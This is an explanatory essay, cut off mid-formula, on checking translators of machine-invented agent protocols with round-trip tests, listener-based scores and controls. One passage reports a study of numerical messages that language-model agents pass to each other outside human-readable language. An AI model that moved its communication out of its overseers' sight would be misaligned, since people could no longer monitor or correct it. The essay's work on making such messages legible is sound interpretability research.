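# Round-Trip and Back-Translation Checks for Translators of Machine-Invented Messages

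## Machine-invented messages and the idea of translating them back

Artificial agents that have to cooperate often do better when they can send each other messages. If researchers give them a channel but no language, training can still produce a system of symbols that helps with the shared task and that no person designed. Such a system is called an emergent protocol, and the field that studies these systems is called emergent communication. People cannot read an emergent protocol just by looking at it, so several research groups have built translators that turn the messages into English. It is hard to tell whether the English is right.

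One old way to check a translation is to translate it back. A round-trip check turns a message into English, turns the English back into a message, and compares the result with the original. It can compare the two messages themselves or how the receiving agent behaves when it gets each one.

### How two networks come to share a protocol

Much of this work uses a referential game. One agent, the sender, receives a target (usually an image) and produces a message. The other agent, the listener, receives the message and several candidate images in random order, and must pick the target. The listener has no other clue, so it can beat chance only if the message carries information about the target. *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2017) credits Lazaridou and colleagues with first showing that simple neural networks can learn to coordinate in this kind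 of image game, using a single symbol per message.

Both networks start with random settings, so the symbols are close to noise at first. After each batch of rounds, the training algorithm compares the listener's choices with the true targets and adjusts both networks to make correct choices more likely. If the sender happens to use symbol 12 slightly more often for images with a lot of green in them, the adjustment makes the listener more likely to choose green candidates when it receives that symbol. The sender then does better by using symbol 12 more consistently for green images, and a chance association becomes a convention. Any other symbol would have worked equally well, and "green" may be only a rough name for whatever mixture of colour and texture separated the images.

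Choosing a discrete symbol is an abrupt step that normally stops the error signal from travelling back from the listener to the sender. Lee and colleagues get around this with an estimator that sends a discrete symbol forward and uses a smooth approximation to carry the error backward. Their agents use English, German or Japanese, and the speaking agent also learns from human captions, which tie its words to their usual meanings. An emergent protocol has no such captions, so only success in the game shapes what a symbol comes to mean.

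In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained senders and listeners on about 117,000 photographs. Each message consisted of six symbols from an alphabet of 64, followed by an end marker, allowing roughly 69 billion different messages. The listener had to pick the target from ten images. Untrained pairs succeeded 13.6% of the time, slightly above the 10% expected by chance. Trained pairs reached about 80% when the nine distractors were random, and about 70% when the distractors showed the same category of object as the target (for example, when all ten photos showed giraffes). The agents used very few of the possible messages. On average, more than 93% of the messages they sent about test images had already appeared in training.

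### Nobody to ask

A translator between French and English normally learns from parallel text, which is sentences that bilingual people have written in both languages. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, point out that a machine-invented protocol has no bilingual speakers and no natural source of parallel text. "Neuralese" is their name for the strings of numbers that their agents exchange. In their example, two simulated cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection. The cars might be reporting their exact coordinates at every step or only announcing when they enter and leave. Either strategy can prevent a crash, so an observer who sees the cars succeed cannot tell which one they are using.

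As a workaround, researchers have made parallel text by pairing each message with something a person wrote about the same image, but Levy and colleagues warn that this may bias the translation. The underlying difficulty, according to Andreas and colleagues, is that even if a person and an agent produce messages in the same situation, the two messages may not serve the same function.

Levy and colleagues suspect that agents who must tell apart images of the same category, as in the giraffe game, rely on low-level features such as camera angle, background and object size. If they are right, the sender's message might mean "small object, pale background", while the human caption for the same photo describes a giraffe eating leaves. A translator that learns from such pairs will learn to write "giraffe". Its output would match the caption well but would be wrong about the message.

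A dictionary for one pair of agents probably does not carry over to another pair either. Levy and colleagues ran the same game from different random starting points and translated messages about the same test images. The images whose messages translated well differed from run to run, so Levy and colleagues conclude that each run develops its own protocol. This evidence is indirect because it compares translation scores rather than the messages themselves, but it is consistent with the symbols being arbitrary.

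### Two translators and two directions

A round trip needs a forward translator, F, which turns an agent's message into English, and a back-translator, G, which turns English into a message. F and G can be separate models or two directions of a single model. Levy and colleagues' system learns both directions, and Andreas and colleagues build dictionaries both ways.

Real protocols are too messy to show the mechanics, so take one with only four messages.

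| Message | What the sender uses it for |
|---|---|
| AX | red circle |
| AY | red square |
| BX | blue circle |
| BY | blue square |

The first letter stands for the colour and the second for the shape. A researcher studying the agents from outside would have only the four strings, the listener's choices, and F's output, not this table.

Now follow one message. The sender receives a red circle and emits AX. F reads AX and writes "red circle". G receives those two words, with no access to the original message, and produces AX. The researcher compares the two strings and finds that they match. This is a message round trip, and in symbols it runs

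m → F(m) → G(F(m)),

where m is the original message. The simplest round-trip score is the share of messages for which G(F(m)) = m.

The check can catch real faults. Suppose F ignores the second letter and writes "red shape" for both AX and AY, and "blue shape" for the other two. The translation no longer shows which red or blue message G should return, so G picks one at random, and the score falls to about 50%. Or suppose F mistranslates AX as "red square". A G that uses English words in their ordinary sense will return AY, and the researcher sees a mismatch. She can tell that something is wrong, but not yet whether the fault is in F or G, because a correct F followed by a faulty G would produce the same mismatch.

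The trip can also start from the other end. An English round trip takes an English text e and runs

e → G(e) → F(G(e)).

G translates "blue square" into BY, and F translates BY back into "blue square". This reverses the order of the message round trip, and it behaves differently in practice. The toy protocol has no way to express size, so if the starting phrase is "large blue square", G can at best produce BY, which F translates as "blue square". The word "large" is lost although neither translator made a mistake. "A square, coloured blue" also comes back as "blue square", with the meaning intact but the wording changed, so a score that counts matching words would be low even though the result is good.

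The direction of the round trip also determines which messages F is tested on. A message round trip can start from messages that the sender sent. In an English round trip, F only translates messages that G generates, which may include strings the sender would never use. The message round trip is therefore the more natural test of whether F can be trusted on the messages the agents actually send.

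### Three practices called back-translation

The literature on translating text into another language and back is hard to follow because "back-translation" refers to three different practices, one of which involves no comparison.

The oldest use of back-translation is to check the quality of translated questionnaires. Psychologists who wanted to ask the same questions in different countries had one bilingual person translate the questionnaire and another translate it back without seeing the original. They then compared the two versions in the original language. *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) made the method famous through a study of 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, but Brislin did not invent it. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) recounts a 1963 survey in Laos by a researcher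 called Fink, who found no one able to translate directly from English to Lao and so went through Thai in both directions.

Machine translation researchers also use "back-translation" for a way of making training data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, wanted to improve an English-to-German system with German text that had no English counterpart. They had a machine translate the German into English and trained the system on the resulting pairs. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) traces the idea to work on statistical translation from 2009 onwards. This method doesn't check whether a message survives a round trip, so "back-translation training" is a less confusing name for it.

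The remaining practice, evaluating a finished translation system, came from the public. When free translation services appeared on the web in the 1990s, people who could not read the output checked its quality by having the same service translate it back. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, describes how popular the habit became among lay users and notes that specialists had distrusted it since at least 1990. The method has since returned to research. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, use it to rank current language models, and they cite Brislin and Sennrich side by side when introducing it. Sennrich and colleagues produced training examples, but a reader could easily conclude from the paired citation that they scored translations this way.

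A check on a translator of agents' messages is an evaluation in this last sense, but people tend to trust it because they trust back-translation for questionnaires. That trust should carry over only in part, because agreement between two independent people is better evidence than agreement between two parts of one system. Brislin's procedure used two translators who had each learned both languages from the world at large, and the researcher could ask them afterwards about a discrepancy. The web user's round trip uses one system in both directions. So does a round trip through a model like Levy and colleagues', in which F and G were trained together on the same data.

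### What the check offers, and what it leaves open

Skorobogat and colleagues list two advantages of translating back for human languages. Nobody has to write reference translations, and the judge only has to compare two English passages, so the judge need not know the other language. Both advantages are much stronger for an emergent protocol, because nobody exists who could write reference translations or read the protocol to judge a translation. A message round trip does not even need a judge of English, because a computer can compare AX with AX, and it can do so for every message the agents have ever sent.

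The alternatives also have problems. Levy and colleagues scored each English translation against five human captions of the image and kept the best match. In one of their better-scoring examples, the message is symbol 35 followed by five 40s, and the translation describes a man on a court with a tennis racket where the caption has a woman. The caption can't show whether F mistranslated the message, because it describes the photograph, and the message may contain nothing about whether the player is a man or a woman. A round trip instead tests whether the English sentence leads G back to symbol 35 and five 40s. Levy and colleagues suggest, as future work, a round trip with the listener as the judge.

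Even for questionnaires, Brislin was cautious about what agreement between the original and the back-translation proves. Coulthard reports that Brislin wrote only that two identical versions "suggest" that the translation between them is equivalent. One of his reasons for caution was that a capable back-translator may make sense of a poor translation and so repair it in the back-translation.

The worry is more serious with agents' messages. The researcher wants a faithful translation, meaning English that an ordinary reader would understand the way the listener understands the message. When AX comes back as AX, she learns that G could recover the message from F's words. No ordinary reader took part, so she needs a separate argument to show that one would take those words to mean "red circle".

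## What has to survive: the message, the listener's action or the listener's belief

A string comparison treats every mismatch alike. But if the sender's AY comes back as AX, the listener may pick the wrong object, or it may pick the same object it would have picked anyway. So before running a round trip, a researcher has to decide what should survive it. For a message round trip, that could be the message itself, the listener's choice, or the listener's belief about what the sender saw. For an English round trip, it is the meaning of the English text. Below, m is the original message and m′ = G(F(m)) is the message that comes back.

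### Four scores

Exact recovery is the share of messages for which m′ = m. A softer version gives partial credit based on edit distance, d, which is the smallest number of symbols one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other:

similarity = 1 − d(m, m′) / (length of the longer message).

AX and AY differ in one of their two symbols, so their similarity is 0.5. That number is hard to interpret because some symbols carry more meaning than others. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches agents' messages for the smallest pieces with their own meaning. In one game, it matched the single symbol 32 to "circle" but the four-symbol string 6, 12, 6, 12 to "green or yellow". Changing one symbol could therefore remove the shape from one message but barely affect the meaning of another.

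The choice score ignores the string and looks at what the listener does with it. Write L(m, C) for the candidate that the listener picks from a set C when it receives m. The score is the share of rounds in which

L(m′, C) = L(m, C).

The check compares the listener's choice on the copied message with its choice on the original, not with the true target. A listener that picks wrongly on the original should also pick wrongly on a good copy.

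The belief score looks at how sure the listener is. "Belief" here only means a probability distribution: for each thing the sender might have seen, how likely the listener takes it to be, given the message and the candidates in view. Call this β(m, C). To compare two such distributions p and q, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ].

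For each possibility x, the formula divides x's probability under p by its probability under q and takes the logarithm. It then averages these logarithms, weighted by the probabilities in p. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under p. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits.

Suppose the original message leaves the listener 90% sure of the left candidate and the returned message leaves it only 60% sure. The listener picks the left candidate both times, so the choice score doesn't change. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the original belief from the returned one is about 0.33 bits, and reversing the order gives about 0.45 bits. In the original order, the divergence is infinite if the returned message gives zero probability to a candidate that the original message leaves possible, so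 in practice one keeps every probability slightly above zero.

If the two messages are identical, the same listener facing the same candidates forms the same belief, and if it always picks the candidate it finds most probable, it also makes the same choice. But equal choices do not imply equal beliefs, as the example of 90% and 60% shows, and equal beliefs do not imply equal messages, because synonyms can produce the same belief.

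For an English round trip, let e′ = F(G(e)) be the English that comes back, and let T(e) be the set of situations that e truly describes. The meaning survives if T(e′) = T(e), so a round trip that turns "blue square" into "a square, coloured blue" passes. Nobody can list all the situations a sentence describes, so a person or a language model has to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing.

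### Why synonyms break exact recovery

*Stability and evolution of synonyms and homonyms in signaling game* (2022) defines synonymy as one concept with several words, and homonymy as one word with several meanings. Adding a fifth message to the toy protocol shows how synonymy affects the scores. The sender now uses both AX and CX for a red circle, and the listener reacts to both in the same way. A faithful F translates both as "red circle". If G always translates "red circle" as AX, every CX comes back as AX, so CX scores zero on exact recovery and 0.5 on edit similarity. But the listener picks the same object with the same confidence for either message, so the choice score is perfect and the divergence is zero.

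A better G would not help, because the English doesn't show which synonym the sender used. F could add that information by writing "red circle" for AX and "a red circle" for CX. This would raise exact recovery to 100%, but the added article would mean nothing to the reader. On a protocol with synonyms, exact recovery therefore gives a faithful translator a lower score than one that hides the choice of synonym in the English.

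There is reason to expect this in real protocols. *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (2020) counts how many different messages each sender produces. If the count exceeds the number of images the task distinguishes, the sender is using several messages for images the task treats as identical. The same study samples 200 messages for each image to measure how consistent the agents are. A sender that samples its messages can describe the same image with two different strings, and so fail exact recovery even against itself. Boldt and Mortensen also report that forms and meanings do not seem to pair strictly in protocols that deep neural networks develop, although an older method for finding meaningful pieces relied on such pairing.

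Perfect synonyms are probably the exception, though. *Stability and evolution of synonyms and homonyms in signaling game* notes that synonymous words in human languages usually have similar rather than identical meanings. If agents are like people in this respect, swapping one near-synonym for another would leave most of the listener's choices unchanged and produce a small but nonzero divergence.

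### A translator that keeps only the colour

Exact recovery is too harsh a test because it counts synonyms as errors. The choice score can be too lenient, depending on which candidates the researcher shows the listener.

In the earlier protocol with four equally frequent messages, F again ignores the second letter and writes only "red" or "blue". This time, G always returns AX for "red" and BX for "blue" instead of guessing. AY then comes back as AX and BY as BX, so exact recovery is again 50%.

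A listener receives each message, sees two candidates and picks the one that shares more attributes with the message, guessing if there is a tie. It is always right when given the original messages.

Suppose the target is a red square and the distractor is a blue square. The sender's AY comes back as AX, which means a red circle. The listener still picks the red square, because it matches the message in colour, while the blue square matches it in neither colour nor shape. The listener also picks correctly when the target is a circle, because AX and BX come back intact. If every distractor differs from its target only in colour, the choice score is 100%.

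If a red circle replaces the blue square, the returned AX fits the distractor perfectly and the target only halfway, so the listener picks the wrong object. The listener makes this mistake for both squares and for neither circle, so the score is 50%.

| How the distractor differs from the target | Exact recovery | Choice score |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 50% | 100% |
| Shape only | 50% | 50% |
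| Colour and shape | 50% | 75% |

In the last row the squares produce ties, and the listener guesses half of them correctly. The translator is the same in all three rows.

Random guessing between two candidates would also give 50%, but this listener is always right about circles and always wrong about squares. A researcher who looked only at the average might conclude that the translation carried nothing, but would see the pattern after breaking the score down by message.

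The belief score does better here, but only if the researcher measures the belief before the listener sees the candidates. Suppose the listener is slightly unsure and gives each letter a 90% chance of having its usual meaning. Before it sees any candidates, AY makes it believe the object is probably a red square, and AX makes it believe the object is probably a red circle. The divergence between these beliefs is about 2.5 bits, so the score shows that the shape was lost. If the listener already has a red square and a blue square in front of it, both messages make it 90% sure of the red square, and the divergence is zero because the candidates have the same shape. If a listener can only score the candidates in front of it, the researcher has to use candidates that differ in many ways, or neither score will show what F discarded.

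### Belief against behaviour in "Translating Neuralese"

Andreas and colleagues make the fullest argument for judging translations by belief. They start from the fact that agents and people act in the same game, even though they share no language. This suggests two ways to define when messages mean the same thing: they lead a listener to act in the same way (the "pragmatic" view), or they give a listener the same belief about what the speaker saw (the "semantic" view). The two definitions usually give the same result, but Andreas and colleagues constructed a small game in which they give different results. Andreas (2018) uses this game again in his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Language*.

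The game uses a large square, a large hexagon and a small circle. One language has the words "square", "hexagon" and "circle". The other has only "few" for shapes with few sides, which covers the square, and "many" for shapes with many sides, which covers the hexagon and the circle. The speaker secretly receives a shape and sends one word. The listener must then pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. Players can always win with the three-word language, but with the two-word language they win at most two times out of three, because "many" covers one large shape and one small one.

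When translating "hexagon" into the two-word language, a translator who wants to preserve the listener's belief should choose "many". This leaves the listener undecided between a hexagon and a circle, which is one bit away from the truth. A translator who wants to preserve the listener's action should choose "few", which makes the listener wrongly certain that the shape is a square but guarantees that they pull the "large" lever. Andreas and colleagues describe the second translator as having to "lie" to get the right action.

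They chose belief because they wanted people to understand what the agents were doing, as well as cooperate with them. This seems right for anyone who wants a faithful translation, and it is a reason not to rely on the choice score alone. Suppose the agents use the language with three words and the reader uses the language with two. F translates "hexagon" as "few", G translates "few" back as "square", and the agents' listener pulls "large", as it would have for "hexagon". The choice score is perfect even though the reader thinks that a six-sided shape is a square.

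### The translation criterion

To turn this into a translator, Andreas and colleagues needed to measure how far apart an agent's message m and an English phrase e are in what they lead a listener to believe. Let x be what the speaker sees and c what the listener sees. The belief after a message is

β(m, c) = p(x | m, c),

which they compute with Bayes' rule. A speaker's situation becomes more probable if a speaker in that situation would be likely to send m, and if the situation was common to begin with. The same calculation works for an English phrase, using the probability that a person in that situation would say it. The distance between the two is

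q(m, e) = average over contexts of D( β(m, c) ‖ β(e, c) ),

where the average counts most heavily those situations in which the agent would be likely to send m and a person would be likely to say e. The translation of m is the phrase with the smallest q. To translate English into an agent's message, one searches the messages instead of the phrases.

Summing over every possible situation would take far too long, so the program draws situations at random, adds some alternative things the speaker might have seen, and computes the divergence on those. A model of the agents supplies the probability of each agent message, and a small neural network trained on records of people playing or describing supplies the probability of each English phrase. The program tries every phrase on a fixed list and keeps the one with the smallest divergence. For the bird game, the list contained the 50 most frequent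 two-word phrases in people's descriptions.

A more conventional method would choose the phrase that people most often produce in the situations where agents send m. But some phrases are common everywhere. If drivers say "ok" all the time, "ok" will often be the most frequent phrase whatever m is for, even though a listener would learn nothing from it. The belief criterion can select a rare phrase if that phrase identifies the right situations. Andreas and colleagues prove a version of this for idealised conditions. If some people follow the same strategy as the agents, and people following different strategies use different words, the criterion selects the phrases of the matching strategy, however few people follow that strategy.

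This criterion is easy to confuse with the belief score of a round trip. The criterion compares what an agent's message leads a listener to believe with what the English leads an English reader to believe, which is close to the definition of a faithful translation. The round trip involves no English reader, since its belief score only compares what m and m′ lead the agents' own listener to believe.

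### How much reward a belief-matching translation can lose

The lever game might suggest that insisting on true beliefs makes cooperation worse. Andreas and colleagues prove that the damage has a limit. Suppose the divergence between a message and its translation is at most D, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward given what it believes. Then

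expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward with a shared language − √(2D).

D is in natural units here (nats), which come from using natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The proof uses the difference between two beliefs to bound the reward lost when the listener's action changes. By Pinsker's inequality, if two beliefs have divergence D, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most δ = √(D/2). When rewards run from 0 to 1, the expected reward of any fixed action also differs by at most δ between the two beliefs. So the action the listener would have chosen after the original message has an expected reward at most δ lower under the belief after the translation. The listener may choose a different action, but only if its expected reward under that new belief is at least as high. Under the original belief, the expected reward of the new choice may be lower by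 at most another δ. The total loss is therefore at most 2δ, which is √(2D). An averaging step (Jensen's inequality) extends the result to many contexts.

The possible loss is 0.2 when D = 0.02 and reaches 1, the whole reward, when D = 0.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing beyond that point. Translating "hexagon" as "many" exceeds this limit, with a divergence of one bit, or 0.69 nats. The listener in that game can in fact lose the whole reward in such a round, since it hears "many" and may well pull "small". The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee only for very good translations. Andreas and colleagues present it as intuition from idealised games with a single message and a single action.

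The argument only compares two beliefs, so it also applies to a message and its round-trip copy. If m and m′ give a rational listener nearly the same belief, the listener loses little by acting on m′. The converse is false, because a listener in the lever game can take the right action with a badly wrong belief.

### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the criterion in three games. In the colour game, a speaker sees two colours and has to communicate one of them. The bird game is the same, but with photographs of birds. In the driving game, two cars have to reach their goals on a small grid. They paid people to play the driving game in pairs, sending each other messages of one to three words through what the instructions called thick fog.

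In the main test, a listener received a translated message and two possible situations, and had to pick the one the speaker had been in. Random guessing would score 50%. For translations into English, the listener was usually a simple statistical model of a human reader, based on which words occurred, regardless of order. This model agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on birds and driving. For translations into the agents' messages, the agents' own model did the guessing.

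| Game and direction | Random translation | Most frequent phrase or message | Belief matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to English | 50% | 72% | 86% |
| Colours, English to agent | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Birds, agent to English | 50% | 57% | 75% |
| Birds, English to agent | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Driving, agent to English | 50% | 45% | 57% |
| Driving, English to agent | 50% | 45% | 61% |

Belief matching beats the conventional method in every row. Agents listening to agents without translation scored 100% on colours, 95% on birds and 85% on driving, so translation still loses a good deal, especially in driving.

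The 86% for colours is higher than the model reader's 83% on people's own colour descriptions. Andreas and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had found a better strategy than the people in the data, and that the translation preserved it. That is plausible, but the 86% was measured with a model listener that disagrees with real people about one time in six, so the result would be stronger with human readers. The translations do look sensible. One colour message came out as "magenta, hot, rose", and in a bird example the phrases were mostly about size and colour.

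Andreas and colleagues also tested behaviour in the driving game. They replayed a human driver's recorded moves and messages, translated the messages for an agent, and let the agent drive the other car. The pair completed 67% of games with either belief matching or the conventional method, and 64% with randomly chosen translations. If each of the 100 held-out games counted once, a three-point gap could easily arise by chance. The average reward separated the methods better (1.54 for belief matching, 1.49 for the conventional method and 1.35 for random translations), but two agents using their own protocol reached 1.93. Completion rate appears to be an insensitive measure of translation quality, since much of driving safely seems not to depend on the messages. In the guessing task, which does depend on them, random translation scored 50% and belief matching 61%.

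None of these experiments was a round trip. According to the paper's slides, the 86% comes from translating agents' messages into English for a model reader, and the 73% from translating people's English into messages for an agent. Nobody passed the English from the first experiment into the second translator, and multiplying the two numbers wouldn't give the round-trip score, which has to be measured separately. If F and G both preserve only colour, colour survives the whole trip, but if F preserves only colour and G only shape, neither survives. Errors in the two directions can also cancel, as when F and G swap the same two labels.

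### Why the English round trip loses detail

The two round trips would not be equally easy even with perfect translators. English has far more sentences than an agent's protocol has messages, so F can give every message with a distinct meaning its own English sentence, and G can reverse this. A message round trip need not lose anything except which of several synonymous messages was sent.

The number of messages in the protocol limits how well a round trip from English can score. If the protocol has K messages, G can produce at most K different outputs, and an F that always translates the same message in the same way can then produce at most K different English texts. If N texts all mean different things and N is larger than K, at most K of them can come back with their meaning intact, so the best possible score is K/N.

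This limit can be severe. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) trained agents to communicate 363 concepts. With messages of at most two symbols, the agents developed only 31 different messages on average, so each one covered about 11 concepts. A round trip of the 363 concept names through such a protocol could return at most 31 of them, or under 9%. With longer messages, the agents developed 293 and then 355 messages, which would raise the ceiling to about 81% and 98%. Since K depends on the agents, a low score on an English round trip may reflect the protocol more than F.

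Captions of photographs can make things worse. Suppose the agents in the giraffe game told the photos apart only by how pale the background is. A caption like "a giraffe eating leaves" doesn't describe the background, so G would have to guess the message. F would then correctly translate that guess into English that has nothing to do with giraffes or leaves.

It therefore helps to separate lost detail from false detail. When "large blue square" comes back as "blue square", every situation that fits the original also fits the result; in the earlier notation, T(e) lies inside T(e′). When it comes back as "blue circle", that is no longer true, and one of the translators has made a mistake. A score that requires equal meaning fails both results. A score that only checks whether the result is still true passes the first and fails the second, but it would also pass a translator that always answered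 "a thing", so evaluators also have to report how much detail survived.

The ceiling can also reveal a result that is too good. If more than 31 of those 363 names came back intact, G must have used strings outside the 31 that the agents use, and F must have learned to decode them, so the agents' protocol did not carry the extra names.

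## Running the check with the agents' own listener

Levy and colleagues had almost everything they needed to let a listener judge a round trip: trained agents, photographs for them to communicate about, and a translator that worked in both directions. They did not run the test, but their results show what difficulties it would involve and provide measured values for its starting point.

### Four games and their translations

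They trained agents on four versions of the game, each with a different rule for choosing the nine distractors. The photographs come from MSCOCO, a public collection that labels 80 categories of object, such as giraffes, grouped into 12 supercategories, such as animals. In the random game, a distractor can be any photograph. In the category game, the distractors share the target's category, so all ten photographs might show giraffes. In the supercategory game, they share the target's supercategory but not its category, so a cow can appear beside a giraffe. In the inter-category game, the nine distractors come from nine different categories, none of them the target's. The photographs can still overlap, since a cycling scene and a tennis scene may both contain a person.

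The translator was a language model trained first on English and then on two separate sets of text, the agents' messages and the human captions, with no message paired with a caption. The table gives the averages for each game. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on the words and short word sequences it shares with a reference. The CLIP score rates how well the English fits the photograph, using a network trained to match pictures with text.

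| Distractors | Listener's accuracy, 2 images | Listener's accuracy, 10 images | BLEU, messages to English | CLIP score | BLEU, English to messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.9% | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 | 27.8 |
| Inter-category | 96.9% | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 | 26.8 |
| Supercategory | 96.4% | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 | 14.6 |
| Category | 93.6% | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 | 39.3 |
| Untrained agents | 54.3% | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 | not reported |

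The translations of trained agents' messages were clearly better than the translations of untrained agents' messages, so F was extracting some information from the messages, though how much is less clear. Human captions have a CLIP score of 0.29, so even the inter-category translations close less than a third of the gap in score between translated noise and human captions.

For comparison, Levy and colleagues trained the same kind of system on Chinese captions, where it reached a BLEU of 5.65. They take the similar scores as encouragement. But because people can read Chinese, they can check how accurate translations with such a score are. In one of the two examples Levy and colleagues print, the system turned a caption about two zebras strolling over grassland into fluent English about a herd of elephants walking across a lush green field.

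Similarly, one translation of an agent's message about a laptop ended with "and a mouse", although the photograph showed no mouse. Levy and colleagues suspect that the translator had learned to write sentences as long as a typical caption and added words to reach that length. They chose the examples in their appendix from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, so the typical translation is probably worse than those examples.

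The last column of the table gives the back-translator's scores. Its best result, 39.3 in the category game, looks high next to the scores for English, but repeated symbols may explain part of it. In that game, the message for a photograph of grazing sheep was symbol 55 followed by five 53s, and the message for two men playing a video game was symbol 44 followed by five 53s. A back-translator that had learned little more than to write 53 would get five of the six symbols right in both cases. Giving its output to the agents' own listener can test whether the remaining symbol matters.

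Levy and colleagues left that question to future work, and as of October 2026, no published study appears to have run the round trip with the listener as judge. The nearest attempts leave out either the English or the listener. In *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook*, Boldt and Mortensen (2026) built rule-based agents that use a phrasebook of message pieces and their meanings to communicate with the original neural agents. The neural agents judge the result, but no step uses English sentences. *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) turns messages about MSCOCO photographs into new images, but keeps only the speaker after training.

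### Replaying the same rounds

The test itself is simple, and most of the work lies in keeping the two halves comparable.

1. Freeze the sender, the listener, F and G, so that none of them learns anything during the test.
2. Play a round with photographs that neither the agents nor the translators saw in training. Save the message m, the ten candidates in their order, and the listener's choice.
3. Translate m into English with F, and save the text.
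4. Give G that text and nothing else. It must not see m, the photograph or the candidates.
5. Give the returned message, m′, to the listener with the same ten candidates in the same order. Save the second choice.
6. Over all rounds, count how often the second choice is the true target (success) and how often it is the same as the first choice (agreement, which is the choice score defined earlier).

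The listener has to be the one that trained with the sender. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) describes pairs of agents that succeeded in more than 95% of their games together, yet each agent failed when paired with a copy of itself, because it had learned to understand its partner's messages but not its own. A result for one pair is also weak evidence about another, since Levy and colleagues' translation scores were almost uncorrelated between training runs.

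G may also produce a message that is not legal, such as one with seven symbols. The researcher needs a rule for this before the test starts, such as counting the round as a failure. If she drops these rounds instead, she keeps the ones in which the translation went well, and the score rises even though the translation is no better.

Replaying the same candidates matters because a new set might be easier or harder, which could change the listener's choice regardless of the translation. Some listeners also pick candidates at random, weighted by the probabilities they assign, so they may choose differently when they get the same message twice. The simplest fix is to make the listener always take its most probable candidate.

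Success and agreement can differ widely. Suppose the listener is right in 78.4% of rounds with the original messages and in 60% with the returned ones. Agreement could then be anywhere from 38.4% to 81.6%. It is highest if every round that succeeds with the returned message also succeeded with the original, and the listener repeats all its original mistakes. It is lowest if the listener corrects all its original mistakes when given the returned messages, but gets many rounds wrong that it had got right.

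That second pattern would be odd, but a milder version is plausible, because G learned from many messages and may turn an unusual one into a more typical one that the listener handles better. Such a round raises the translator's success score but lowers its agreement score. The lower agreement score is correct, because the English did not carry what the sender sent. Success is the better measure if the goal is for people and agents to cooperate through the translator, while agreement is better for finding out what the agents are telling each other.

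### What to compare the score with

A success rate of 60% means little without reference points such as chance, which is 10% with ten candidates, and the listener's accuracy on the original messages. In the inter-category game, that accuracy was 78.4%, so the listener was wrong in more than a fifth of rounds even without translation. A perfect translator would also score 78.4%, and measuring it against 100% would count the agents' mistakes as translation errors.

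The listener's actual floor may be higher than the calculated chance rate. To measure it, the researcher replaces F's output with a blank text, runs G on that, and plays the rounds as before. G still produces some message, probably a common one, but this message can't depend on the target. If targets and distractors are picked by the same rule, the listener should succeed about 10% of the time. If it does better, it is getting information about the target from the candidates alone. This could happen in the inter-category game. If photographs of people are common among the targets, but each category is equally likely to supply a distractor, a listener that favors people will beat chance. The control is worth repeating with a fixed, uninformative sentence such as "a photo", since G may never have been trained on an empty input.

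Another control is to shuffle the text. The researcher keeps all of F's translations but assigns them to the wrong rounds, so that G might receive the English for a tennis match when the target is a sandwich. (Scrambling the words within each sentence is a separate test of word order.) The text is as fluent and detailed as before, but it is no longer matched to the target. If the score hardly falls, it depended little on the content of the English. She can make this control stricter by swapping translations only between photographs of the same category. If two giraffe photographs can exchange translations without lowering the score, the listener used no detail in the English more specific than "giraffe".

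*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) shows why it helps to run both controls. It studies numerical messages that one language model passes to another without any English in between. In its first task, the receiver was right 72.9% of the time with the matching message, 9.3% with a message from a different example and 8.6% with no message, so the mismatched message helped about as little as having none. In a harder task, the figures were 100%, 0% and 9.8%. There, the receiver followed the mismatched message to a wrong answer every time, so it did worse than if it had guessed.

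The same study replaced the fact the sender reported with a different one, and in the harder task the receiver switched to the new answer in every case. A round-trip check can use the same method. The researcher takes the sender's message for one of the distractors, sends it through F and G, and sees whether the listener picks that distractor. If it does, that is stronger evidence than a drop in the score, because damaged messages also lower scores but would not lead the listener to one particular image.

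Agreement needs its own baseline, because a listener that tends to pick bright photographs whatever the message will often make the same choice for m and m′ even if they have nothing in common. Ten per cent is then too low, and the agreement that remains with shuffled texts is a better baseline.

### A hypothetical result

To put these numbers together, take a made-up result for the inter-category game. The listener's accuracy before the round trip is the 78.4% that Levy and colleagues measured, chance is 10%, and the 60% after the round trip is invented. The share of the above-chance accuracy that survives is

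(60 − 10) / (78.4 − 10) = 50 / 68.4 ≈ 73%.

Dividing 60 by 78.4 would give 77%, which is too high, because a translator that destroyed every message would still score 10 / 78.4, or about 13%.

It is tempting to read the 73% as the share of messages that survived. This is correct under one assumption. Let A be the accuracy before the round trip, c the chance level and r the share of messages that come back working as well as they did originally. If the listener guesses at random on all the others, its accuracy afterwards is

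A′ = rA + (1 − r)c,

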